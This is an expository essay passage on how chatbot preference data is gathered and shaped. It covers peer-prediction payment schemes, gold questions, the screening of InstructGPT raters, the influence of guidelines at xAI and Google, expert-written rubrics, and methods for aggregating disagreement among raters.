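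Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offered a method in which the organiser does not need to know the probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone else will answer. Prelec's rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people collectively predicted. In its usual form, the score for an answer is

ln (actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

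and a second score rewards people for predicting accurately.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose raters who prefer letter B expect 35 percent of people to prefer it, while raters who prefer A expect only 20 percent to prefer B. A rater who prefers B expects most of the others to prefer A and therefore to underestimate B's support. She expects B's actual share to be 35 percent and the average prediction, which the rule calculates as a geometric average, to be about 24.3 percent. She would then expect to score about 0.36 for reporting B and −0.13 for reporting A. The same reasoning leads a rater who prefers A to report A. A rater who believes she is in the minority can therefore still do best by saying what she thinks, which simple payment for agreement does not allow.

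The method would be expensive for labs, because raters have to make a prediction with every choice and Prelec's guarantee requires a very large number of people to judge each item. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, considered such large numbers infeasible for crowd work, where every additional report costs money. A later version of the method works with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that its highest possible reward goes to raters who all give the same answer without looking at the item.

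### Subtracting blind agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh make use of the fact that each rater judges many items. A rater earns a point for matching a colleague on a shared item, minus the rate at which the two would match by chance:

pay = (1 if they match, 0 if not) − [a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂)]

Here a₁ and a₂ are the shares of other items that the first and second rater marked A, and the two sets of other items must not overlap. If both raters always mark A, they match every time and the formula subtracts 1, so they earn nothing. If both flip coins, they match half the time and the formula subtracts one half, so they again earn nothing on average. If both read carefully and are right 80 percent of the time, and A is the right answer on half of the items, they match 68 percent of the time. The formula still subtracts one half on average, so they earn an average of 0.18 points per item.

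Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest work by everyone is an equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. They also showed that if each item has even a small chance of reaching a trusted rater, careful, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even if the vendor doesn't know who the trusted raters are.

The rewards shrink when one answer is nearly always right. If 95 percent of the items had the same correct answer, the careful raters would earn about 0.03 points per item, which might be too little to justify the effort. That could matter in content moderation, where most posts may be harmless. A vendor comparing two chatbot answers can avoid this problem by shuffling their order.

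The proof also assumes that every item has a right answer and that careful raters find it more often than not, which is a more serious limitation for preference data. Under that assumption, a careful rater has no reason to expect the majority to disagree with her, so the rater who prefers B and expects 65 percent of others to mark A does not fit the model. If her colleagues mark A and B equally often on other items, the formula subtracts one half whatever she reports, and she still earns 0.30 more by reporting A. The rule removes the reward for answering blindly, but she can still gain by guessing the majority's view of each item.

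### Length as a shared cue

These guarantees also assume that raters can coordinate only on the judgment the buyer wants. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argued in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this is unrealistic. Their main example was students grading one another's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical mistakes without following its argument. Someone comparing two chatbot answers can also see these features without following what the answers say.

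Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, following such a cue can earn raters more points than honest work. Suppose all raters pick the longer answer, and the longer answer appears first half of the time. They match on every item, the formula subtracts one half, and each earns 0.50 points. The careful raters in the previous example earned 0.18 and had to read everything. Raters can reach this outcome without conspiring if each expects the others to go by length.

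Gao and colleagues proved that the same problem can arise under any payment rule that uses only the raters' reports and does not require the organiser to know in advance how those reports should be distributed. In some situations, everyone would be better off reporting a cue that takes little effort to check, such as length. The rule uses only a list of As and Bs, and a list based on length can have the same statistical pattern as a list based on quality. If both lists earn the same payment, raters prefer the one that takes less work.

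They therefore recommended checking some answers against a trusted evaluator and paying a flat amount for everything else. An invented example shows why this can require fewer checks than a scheme that also uses peer prediction. Suppose careful reading takes effort that a rater values at 12 cents per item, and matching the trusted evaluator on a checked item pays $4. A careful rater matches 80 percent of the time, and a rater who judges by length matches 50 percent. Careful reading then earns an extra $1.20 per checked item, so it is worth the effort if the vendor checks at least 10 percent of the items.

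Now suppose the vendor pays for unchecked items by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, at 40 cents a point. If everyone else goes by length, a rater who reads carefully loses 20 cents on each unchecked item, and the vendor has to check about 23 percent of items to make reading worthwhile. It has to check about 19 percent just to make raters better off when they all read carefully than when they all go by length. The peer payments reward going by length when the other raters do, so the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the effort of reading. Gao and colleagues proved that all the applicable peer-prediction rules they knew of require more checking than flat payments do. They also reported that a system of checks and flat payments had worked well over three years in a large class.

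Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. The disagreement is partly about whether raters share cues they can notice with little effort. Peer payments can replace expert checks if raters share no such cues, but may make more checks necessary if they do. Chatbot answers differ visibly in length, formatting and tone, so Gao and colleagues' assumption that raters share such cues seems closer to the truth here. But their result depends on trusted, unbiased evaluators, which a vendor doesn't have for questions of taste. They also treated rewards as free, as grades and points are, whereas a vendor pays its raters in money.

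### Replies from theory and experiment

One reply accepts that bad equilibria exist but argues that raters may not end up in them. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, a 2016 paper by Parkes and others, extended Dasgupta and Ghosh's idea to questions with more than two answers. Under its rule, called Correlated Agreement, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and honesty pays strictly more than answering without any information. Gao and colleagues were responding to this kind of guarantee when they objected that a rater who judges by length does have information, but the wrong kind.

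*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) studies raters who adjust their behaviour over time in response to what they earn. For questions with two possible signals, a certain family of learning methods leads everyone to report honestly under Correlated Agreement. Raters are therefore less likely to drift into collusion than the list of equilibria might suggest. But this is a mathematical result about idealised learners, and a person who discovers early that the longer answer usually matches other raters' choices may learn to pick it instead of reporting honestly.

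*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a rule designed specifically for comparisons. Earlier rules based on many tasks treat the tasks as interchangeable, but comparisons are connected. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. The rule uses these connections by bringing in a third answer, C. If a rater chooses A over B, she earns a bonus when one colleague prefers C to B and is penalized when another prefers C to A. Her choice suggests that B is weak and A is strong, so she should expect the bonus more often than the penalty.

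In their model, honest reporting pays at least as well as any other strategy that all raters adopt together. But the model assumes each rater has only her own impression of which answer is better, and a ranking by length would pass the same test. If A is longer than B and C's length is random, C will be longer than B two times in three but longer than A only one time in three.

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) returned to plain payment for agreement and identified conditions under which it works. Raters rank several items and earn money for each pair they order the same way as a colleague. A rater does best by reporting honestly if, given everything she knows, a colleague is more likely to agree than disagree with her about each pair. Several standard statistical models of ranking satisfy this condition, because they assume that raters observe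 one underlying order with some error and have no reason in advance to favour any item.

The result also holds for cautious raters, not only those who care just about their average pay, because honest reporting gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of pay as any other report would. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, had found that no existing method naturally offered this guarantee without strong assumptions.

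The rater who expects 65 percent of others to disagree with her violates the central condition. Chen and colleagues give a similar example of a reviewer who thinks a paper is weak but expects her peers to accept nearly everything. Their stronger claim, that honesty also beats joint strategies, holds only if raters cannot coordinate on some outside ordering of the items. Raters could presumably use length for this. Paying for agreement is therefore safest when a rater's own opinion is her best guide to what others think, and riskier when she knows her taste is unusual or when everyone knows what the crowd likes.

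Experiments have not settled whether people report truthfully under peer-prediction methods. Gao and colleagues cited three studies in which people did and one, from 2014, in which they colluded on uninformative answers. In one of the three favourable studies, from 2011, Shaw and colleagues hired workers in an online labour market to do content analysis and tried a range of social and financial incentives. The workers did better than chance overall, but their results varied considerably with the difficulty of the task. Accuracy improved when the researchers offered financial incentives and also asked workers to think about how their peers would respond.

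That is encouraging for tasks with answers a researcher can mark right or wrong. Thinking about how others will read a passage may well make people read it more carefully. But the same exercise could have the opposite effect on a question of taste, because it draws a rater's attention to the majority view just as she is deciding what to report.

For training chatbots, this work is still mostly theory. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan set out three properties that a good scheme should have. Roughly, raters should not be able to settle into answering blindly (uninformed equilibrium incompatibility), honesty should be a rater's best response to honest colleagues (ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility), and effort should be worth making (effort competitiveness). Their abstract proposes a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove"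 has all three. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to models instead of people, scoring one model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer.

### Gold questions and the buyer's opinion

Gold questions compare a rater's answers with the buyer's instead of with other raters'. They are a form of the checks that Gao and colleagues recommended, and they take little work because the buyer sets each answer once and can test many people with it. To pass, a rater has to find the truth on a factual item, provided the buyer got it right, but has to guess the buyer's opinion on a contested one.

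Suppose a vendor tests raters on ten pairs of condolence letters and requires them to match its own choice on at least eight. If 70 percent of people would agree with the vendor on each pair, a careful and honest rater has about a 38 percent chance of passing. A rater who has worked out what the vendor likes can pass every time. The test would measure how well raters know the vendor's taste, but its results would appear to show how careful they are.

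In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a follow-up to the audit work described earlier, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded that the answers to gold questions should be certain, because an even split doesn't show whether a rater was careful. The questions should also look like ordinary items, because raters who can spot the tests will save their effort for them. Their examples of unsuitable items are two short histories of the bed and two lists of tips for attending a seminar, where neither response is clearly better. The researchers suggest using at least a few tens of gold questions, since raters can more easily game a small set.

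To find suitable items, they use an existing reward model. It estimates the probability p that people would prefer the first response, and they calculate

certainty = 2 × |p − ½|

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when the model has no doubt. A pair that divides people 70 to 30 scores 0.4. They then select the items with the highest scores. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90 percent of the top tenth of items.

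This method is cheap, but it can pass old errors on to new raters. If earlier raters favoured long answers, the reward model may rank a wrong answer first with high confidence because it is longer. The vendor would then penalise raters who noticed the error. High agreement with the recorded labels does not rule this out, because those labels may have the same bias. In one of the six datasets, GPT-4 supplied the ratings. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts review the model's selection, which would help if the experts check the facts independently.

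They also ran an experiment with 90 raters recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each rater saw nine pairs of responses and judged which response in each pair was safer. Two of the nine were tests, and raters who passed both earned a bonus of half the base payment. For 45 raters, the tests were ordinary-looking gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two questions with a note that this was an attention check and that they should select a particular response.

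Raters who passed the ordinary-looking gold questions got 92.2 percent of the remaining seven questions right, compared with 81.1 percent for those who failed. With the labelled attention checks, the figures were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. The gap between raters who passed and those who failed was therefore 11 percentage points with the gold questions and 7 with the attention checks.

That difference of four points is small for 90 people answering seven questions each, since a single question changes a rater's score by 14 points. A flaw may also have weakened the attention checks. In one, a user wanted to make a former partner feel bad on social media, and the note told raters to select the response that explained how. A conscientious rater who followed the main instruction and chose the safer response would have failed. The experiment compared people who passed with people who failed, so it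 is better evidence that gold questions can identify careful raters than that they make raters more careful.

Liu and colleagues deliberately used nine questions with fairly clear answers, so their experiment did not test what happens when people legitimately disagree. Gold questions could still affect those cases. If tests look like ordinary items, a rater who prefers letter B but expects the vendor to prefer A cannot rule out that the pair is a test. An honest answer earns her nothing extra if it isn't and may lose her the bonus if it is, so even a small chance of a test gives her a reason to report A. A vendor could remove this motive by promising to test raters only on questions with clear answers, but the raters would have to believe the promise.

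## Instructions, rubrics and the choice of raters

Buyers introduce their opinions through gold questions while raters are working. They also do so earlier, when they choose whom to hire, write the guidelines and pick examples to illustrate them. By the first paid comparison, a rater has usually learned a good deal about which answers the buyer likes.

### Forty raters and a soft cutoff

The best-documented case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model released before ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model answers by quality, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The researchers had done the flagging and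 ranking themselves, and used about 75 percent agreement with their own answers on each task as a soft cutoff. They made the final choice subjectively.

Requiring 75 percent agreement is demanding for a matter of taste. In an earlier project on rating summaries, researchers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Even so, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, researchers typically screen raters by their agreement with one another and with experts, and keep those who agree with the experts most.

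Like gold questions about taste, such a test can reject careful people who don't share the buyer's preferences. Suppose it has 60 pairs of answers. In 40 of them, one answer is plainly better, and any careful candidate agrees with the researchers 90 percent of the time. In the other 20, one answer is cautious and the other is direct, and the researchers always prefer the cautious one. A candidate who shares their taste picks the cautious answer 80 percent of the time, and a candidate with the opposite taste picks it 20 percent of the time. The first will agree with the researchers on about 52 pairs (87 percent) and the second on about 40 (67 percent). A 75 percent cutoff admits the first and usually rejects the second, although they were equally careful.

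If candidates are evenly divided between the two tastes, an unscreened team would choose caution over directness half the time, and the reward model would learn to score the two equally. A team of only raters who favor caution would choose it 80 percent of the time, and the reward model would learn to score caution about 1.4 higher than directness.

OpenAI found no sign that screening its raters had a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77 percent of the time compared with 73, so screening had not produced an unusually like-minded team. But GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, so people with quite different tastes could agree that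 InstructGPT was better. Comparisons between two good answers would have been more likely to reveal differences between the groups.

The researchers acknowledged that the model reflected "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and themselves. The raters were mainly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model by supplying most of the prompts. OpenAI had picked those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

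OpenAI has since published less about its raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what labs disclose, found no further information about how the company hired and prepared them for GPT-4 and later work.

### One team, two sets of priorities

While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about". A useful answer with a false claim could therefore rank above a less useful but truthful one in training and below it in the evaluation, even if the same person judged them honestly both times.

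They had a practical reason for the difference. A model that sometimes puts safety before the user's request has to refuse some requests, and they left the difficult decisions about when it should refuse for later work. As a result, the training labels recorded which answer raters found more helpful, not necessarily which one they thought better overall.

Instructions can also have unintended effects. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed factors such as the material of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their instructions were partly responsible. They had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which may have led raters to favour hedging in general, and the reward model then learned that preference.

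### What raters learn from examples

A guideline usually comes with a few examples, and people copy more from them than the buyer may want. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for testing language models, most of them made up of questions written by crowd workers. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples the workers had seen. On average, 73 percent of the examples followed the pattern, as did about 61 percent of what the workers wrote.

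The QUOREF dataset tests whether a model can work out who or what a phrase refers to. In the instructions given to the workers who wrote its questions, 36 percent of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words. Workers then used that form in about 59 percent of their own questions. The task itself might lend itself to such questions, so the researchers also looked at what workers wrote for QUOREF and one other dataset when the instructions contained no examples. The patterns became much rarer, which suggests that the examples were largely responsible.

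Giving workers more examples did not reliably reduce the copying. In five datasets the pattern was more common in the workers' writing than in the instructions, and those datasets tended to have more examples than the rest. The copying also affected the models. One model, trained only on the pattern-following questions from a numerical reasoning dataset, scored 76 on similar questions and 32 on the others. Larger models trained on the full datasets had a much smaller gap, about 3 percent on average.

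These workers wrote material instead of comparing two answers, so the percentages don't apply to preference data. Raters who compare answers probably have the same habit, because a rater who is unsure what a guideline means by "unbiased" will look for an example.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its raters that kind of help. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described a training document for the "tutors" who rate the company's chatbot, Grok. It contained ten principles, including "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge", along with sample answers that xAI had marked as either a shining example or a violation. In one of these, a user asked whether it was possible to be racist against white people. Grok said yes, then added that racism is often systemic and that its impact on marginalised groups may be different. xAI marked the answer as a violation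 on the grounds that the word "however" undermined what should have remained "a hard yes".

A tutor who had read only the principle could have defended either version as unbiased, but one who had also seen the example and wanted to keep the job would know which to choose. The examples did not all lean the same way politically, since xAI also praised an answer that called the "one-drop rule" (which classed any American with a black ancestor as black) antiquated and simplistic.

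Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one thought it was designed to filter out tutors with left-leaning views. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work". xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The documents are good evidence of what xAI wanted from its tutors, but the claim about filtering rests on one worker's impression. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, said xAI seemed to be the biggest company actively trying to take a political stance. He also said little is known about how other labs train their chatbots on polarising issues, so part of the difference between xAI and its competitors may be that its instructions leaked.

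### Learning to think like the client

A buyer can also teach raters what it wants by rejecting their work. In 2019, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia (*Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, 2020). They asked people there, and managers at similar firms, what quality meant. The wording varied, but the answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

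One prospective client let the Buenos Aires team invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. Several members worried about what the client really wanted, and Nati, a quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. Elisabeth, a reviewer, recalled an earlier project on which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She decided that "I had been wrong all along" rather than that the client had a different opinion.

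Her reaction makes it harder to separate what raters believe from what they report. A rater who hides a minority view to earn a bonus still holds that view, and might reveal it in an anonymous survey. But if a rejection has changed her mind, her survey answers would match her ratings, and the survey would not reveal the buyer's influence.

In Sofia, the researchers watched workers sort photographs of faces by sex, age and ethnicity, using a client's list of categories. When one researcher asked Ali, the project manager, how anyone could tell whether a woman was over 65, he said, "Everything is clear!" as he zoomed in on wrinkles that the researcher could hardly see.

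Deferring to a client is often sensible, because the client knows what the product is for and may have collected the images itself. Miceli and colleagues chose companies with traditional hierarchies, partly because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there. Deference may be weaker among freelancers who compare chatbot answers at home and never speak to a client, but they still see the guidelines and learn when a vendor rejects their work.

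### Two rule changes for Google's raters

Ouyang and colleagues generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. Android Authority reported that Google's Gemini raters could do the same for subjects such as coding and maths until Google withdrew that permission in December 2024. After that, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*, they could skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful.

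Whether raters can skip questions they don't understand could change the result of a comparison. Suppose 100 raters see two answers to a question about heart medicine. Only 20 of them know the subject, and 17 of those choose the accurate answer. The other 80 can judge only style, and because the wrong answer reads better, only 32 of them choose the accurate one. If the 80 skip the question, the accurate answer wins with 85 percent of the votes. If they have to rate it, the accurate answer gets 49 of the 100 votes and loses.

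Google could avoid this by using the notes in which raters had to say what they didn't know. If it counted the 80 ratings only as judgments of style, it would lose nothing and would learn which answer was easier to read. The old rule also had a drawback, because widespread skipping leaves specialised questions with few ratings. Google told Engadget that its raters perform a wide range of tasks across many products, and a layperson can judge whether a medical answer is clear.

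One of GlobalLogic's super raters told the Guardian that he had recently had to check the accuracy of answers to one query on astrophysics and another on maths, though he had "no knowledge" of either subject. Casilli reproduced the article.

In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave raters new guidelines on hateful, explicit and violent content. Repeating such material no longer counted as a safety violation, as long as the model had not produced it itself. Rachael Sawyer, a rater, said that until February the model could not use racial slurs at all, but that it could now repeat a slur the user had typed.

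Google said its AI policies on hate speech had not changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception to its generative AI rules for cases where substantial benefits to the public, as in art or education, outweigh the harm. The Guardian, which saw a copy of the April guidelines, thought the exception matched them. Such an exception makes sense because a chatbot that can never repeat an insult can't translate a threatening letter or help a teacher discuss a racist pamphlet. However, a rater may be unable to tell the teacher from someone who just enjoys the insult.

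The new rule changed what the labels mean. A rater could mark an answer as a violation in January and an identical answer as acceptable in May without changing her mind. If a lab trained a reward model on both sets of ratings, the model would learn from contradictory labels. Even if Google uses these ratings only to measure its systems, the measured rate of violations would fall after the new rule without any change in the model's answers.

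### A policy or a poll

A company is entitled to have such policies, and it hires raters to apply them. Somebody has to decide when a chatbot may repeat a slur, and the company, which will answer for the result, has at least as good a claim to decide as a few dozen contractors. A restaurant inspector likewise applies the hygiene code rather than his own preferences. On this view, a rater who follows a guideline she disagrees with has done her job, and it is not a defect that her rating differs from her belief. Without the guideline, her ratings still might not reflect her beliefs, as the petrol station project showed.

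Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, raters say what they personally think, and the buyer records the variety of their answers, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one view that the buyer has written down. The researchers consider neither better in general. A sociologist studying attitudes to hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

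"Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks" reports an experiment showing how much labels can vary with the instructions raters receive. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinion, one applied detailed guidelines, and one received only a short definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (agreement corrected for chance) |
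|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no real difference, and people who received it seem to have relied on their own views. With detailed guidelines, agreement rose by about 20 points. If people split in the same proportion on every post, this would correspond to the majority growing from about 85 percent to 97 percent. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the guidelines probably raised agreement by leading people to set their own opinions aside.

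A buyer is right to want high agreement among raters in prescriptive annotation, where disagreement suggests that a rater has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. High agreement does not indicate quality in descriptive annotation.

A prescriptive label is misleading when presented as what people prefer. Under the April guidelines, one could accurately report that an answer complied with the rules for Google's raters, but not that the raters found it acceptable. The mistake is easy to make because the industry calls its records preference data whatever instructions the raters had. If a lab's raters followed a rulebook and the lab describes its model as aligned with "human preferences", it is claiming public support for its own policy. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this mistake by stating whose preferences they meant.

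Much preference data fits neither category, because raters follow the guidelines where they are clear and their own taste elsewhere. Röttger and colleagues call this an undesirable middle ground, since the labels neither capture a range of opinion nor apply one policy consistently. A buyer could measure the problem by asking some raters both which answer in each pair the guidelines favour and which they would rather receive.

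### Rubrics and the models that apply them

Since 2025, labs have relied more heavily on a stricter form of prescriptive annotation, in which professionals write rubrics for work that can't be tested automatically. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes an industry in which some people write rubrics, some score the rubrics, and others use them to judge chatbot answers or to write a model answer that meets every criterion.

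Vendors still choose who does this work. Applicants to Mercor take an AI-run interview tailored to their field, which staff then review, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor appeals to experts' authority when recruiting them, and its *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* listing for designers includes the promise that "your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against". The people who apply a rubric have a narrower job. For *JSON-fluent & Rubrics Expert*, a weekend project paying $50 to $175 an hour, Mercor sought graders to assess model outputs against existing criteria.

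In a simple rubric, each criterion is worth a number of points, and an answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets. The points assigned to each criterion can determine which of the two ibuprofen answers scores higher. Answer A is brief and correct, while answer B is warm, well organised and wrong.

| Criterion | Points, first version | Points, second version | Met by |
|---|---|---|---|
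| Warns that ibuprofen can weaken some blood pressure drugs | 5 | 3 | A |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist | 2 | 1 | A |
| Uses clear headings | 2 | 3 | B |
| Has a warm tone | 1 | 3 | B |
| Total | A 7, B 3 | A 4, B 6 | |

A grader gives the same four correct yes-or-no answers under both versions of the rubric, but A wins under the first and B under the second. Neither version deducts points for telling patients that a risky combination is harmless, because the author did not think of that error. A five-point deduction for it would put A ahead under both.

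A nurse who grades these answers may be certain that A is better, but she can't record that on the form. Her judgment affects the score only where a criterion needs interpretation, such as whether the tone is warm. The rubric's author has more influence, but has to decide what makes a good answer in general, perhaps without seeing the answers the model will eventually write. In a pairwise comparison, the nurse could have taken into account an error that nobody had foreseen.

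A rubric states the reasons for a rating, so a second expert can dispute them. With only a click, no one can tell whether the rater chose an answer for its accuracy or its headings. A cardiologist who spends an afternoon writing a good rubric may also improve medical accuracy more than hundreds of laypeople choosing the answer that reads better.

Once the criteria are written down, a lab can have a model apply them instead of a person. CBS News reported that developers write manuals of their preferred ethical stances, which human reviewers or AI systems then use as a rubric for improving the chatbot's answers. The lab may also collect scores from human graders to train or check the automatic rater. If the automatic rater matches human graders on 95 percent of the criteria, that is good evidence that it applies the rubric as they do, but it doesn't show that the rubric is good. If the rubric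 omits the false reassurance about ibuprofen, neither the graders nor the model will score it, so their ratings will still agree, and the lab can then repeat the omission across millions of answers.

Written principles still leave room for judgment when they conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this discretion, by analogy with the freedom a judge has when the law is unclear. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. One answer lists possible causes, including a brain tumour; another tells the user to see a doctor; and a third offers reassurance. A rater who puts accuracy first will choose differently from one who mainly wants to reduce the user's anxiety, and both can cite a principle to support their choice.

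They found that raters in two public datasets of safety ratings had a great deal of discretion and often made choices that went against the principles for no apparent reason. Some of these choices were probably careless, but others may have reflected sensible considerations that the principles left out. Reward models trained on the ratings could closely reproduce how the human raters prioritized different principles. Language models trained with those reward models did not do so reliably, and the priorities of three widely used chatbots of the time differed significantly from those of the human raters. A model given a rubric therefore still exercises discretion when principles conflict, and the lab has to measure separately whether the model's choices match what the rubric's author would have wanted.

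The lab makes some of the most important choices. It decides which professions and tasks to buy rubrics for, and sometimes it wants rubrics only for problems that its current model fails. It can also change how many points each criterion is worth after the expert has finished. Experts usually can't tell what happens to their criteria, because vendors refer to the lab only as "the client" and often don't explain what a project is for.

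Röttger and colleagues count visibility among the main benefits of prescriptive annotation, because people who can read a guideline can challenge it. People outside the companies that own commercial rubrics mostly can't read them. According to 科技迷M, one Mercor agreement lets workers say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Doctors or patients who might object to how many points a lab gives for a warm tone can't find out the number.

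## Filtering and averaging disagreement

A lab trains its model toward one score per answer, but raters who see the same two answers often disagree about which is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, from the chip company NVIDIA, three to five raters scored each answer from one to five. The researchers ignored pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference, and still found that raters preferred different answers in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's.

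The researchers then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes. In one disagreement, a user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Differences in length contributed to 38 percent of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44 percent in the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14 percent and 24 percent, respectively, so more careful raters would still disagree about many of these pairs.

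### Majority vote

Aggregators most often settle such cases by majority vote. This gives them one label per item and no contradictions to explain to a customer, but it discards the size of the majority. If 70 percent of people prefer answer A and the aggregator asks five people, A wins the vote 84 percent of the time. A reward model trained on such votes therefore learns a score gap of 1.64 instead of 0.85. Asking more people exaggerates the gap further, because A would win almost every vote among a hundred raters.

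Zhang and colleagues found that reward models barely distinguish pairs of answers that raters disagreed about from pairs they agreed on. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, rated the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a preference, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

Majority voting is only part of the reason. Training on every rater's label made the models less confident in general, but they still treated contested pairs much like ones raters agreed on. A reward model probably learns from the whole dataset that, say, longer answers tend to win, and then applies that pattern to pairs where people disagree about length.

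### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way to weight people by their reliability without knowing any correct answers. They designed it for patient records, where several observers may record the same detail differently and nobody can check the truth. Applied to ratings, it works as follows:

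1. Take a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers, and estimate how often that rater says A when the answer is A and when it is B.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent of the time. On a question about ibuprofen, the first rater chooses A and the others choose B. If A and B are equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of A are

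(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so the method gives A an 80 percent chance of being right, although B won the vote. The aggregator gets much of the benefit of an expert check without paying an expert.

Estimating raters' reliability from how often they agree assumes that each item has a correct rating and that raters make mistakes independently. If most raters choose the longer answer without reading, they agree with one another, so the method scores them as reliable and a rater who read the answers as unreliable.

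On questions of taste, the method can count dissenters' votes as evidence for the answer they rejected. Suppose three raters like formal condolence letters and two like warm ones, and each follows their own taste 80 percent of the time. Over many items, the method settles on the formal letter as the right answer, and estimates that the three are right 80 percent of the time and the other two only 20 percent. Someone who is wrong 80 percent of the time is as informative as someone who is right 80 percent of the time, once their answers are reversed. When the three choose the formal letter and the two choose the warm one, each of the five votes therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the formal letter by four. The resulting odds are 1,024 to 1, where a simple count would show a split of 60 to 40.

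### Dropping contested items

An aggregator can also delete the items on which raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues note that NVIDIA's original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. Deletion can make sense when an unclear prompt causes the disagreement. One HelpSteer2 user told the model to pretend to be a database server, and raters could reasonably differ over whether the model should describe itself or display a command line.

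Deleting divided items also improves the aggregator's agreement figures. Suppose two raters agree 82 percent of the time on 70 of 100 items, and 50 percent of the time on the remaining 30, where opinion is evenly divided. Average agreement is about 72 percent. Deleting the 30 divided items raises it to 82 percent, although no rater has become more careful.

Users will still ask about the deleted subjects, and the reward model will have to score the answers by extrapolating from the items that people agreed on. In MultiPref, some of the contested pairs involved disagreements over when a chatbot should refuse a request, so deleting them would leave the reward model with less guidance on refusals, where a lab has reason to want more.

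### One score for people who differ

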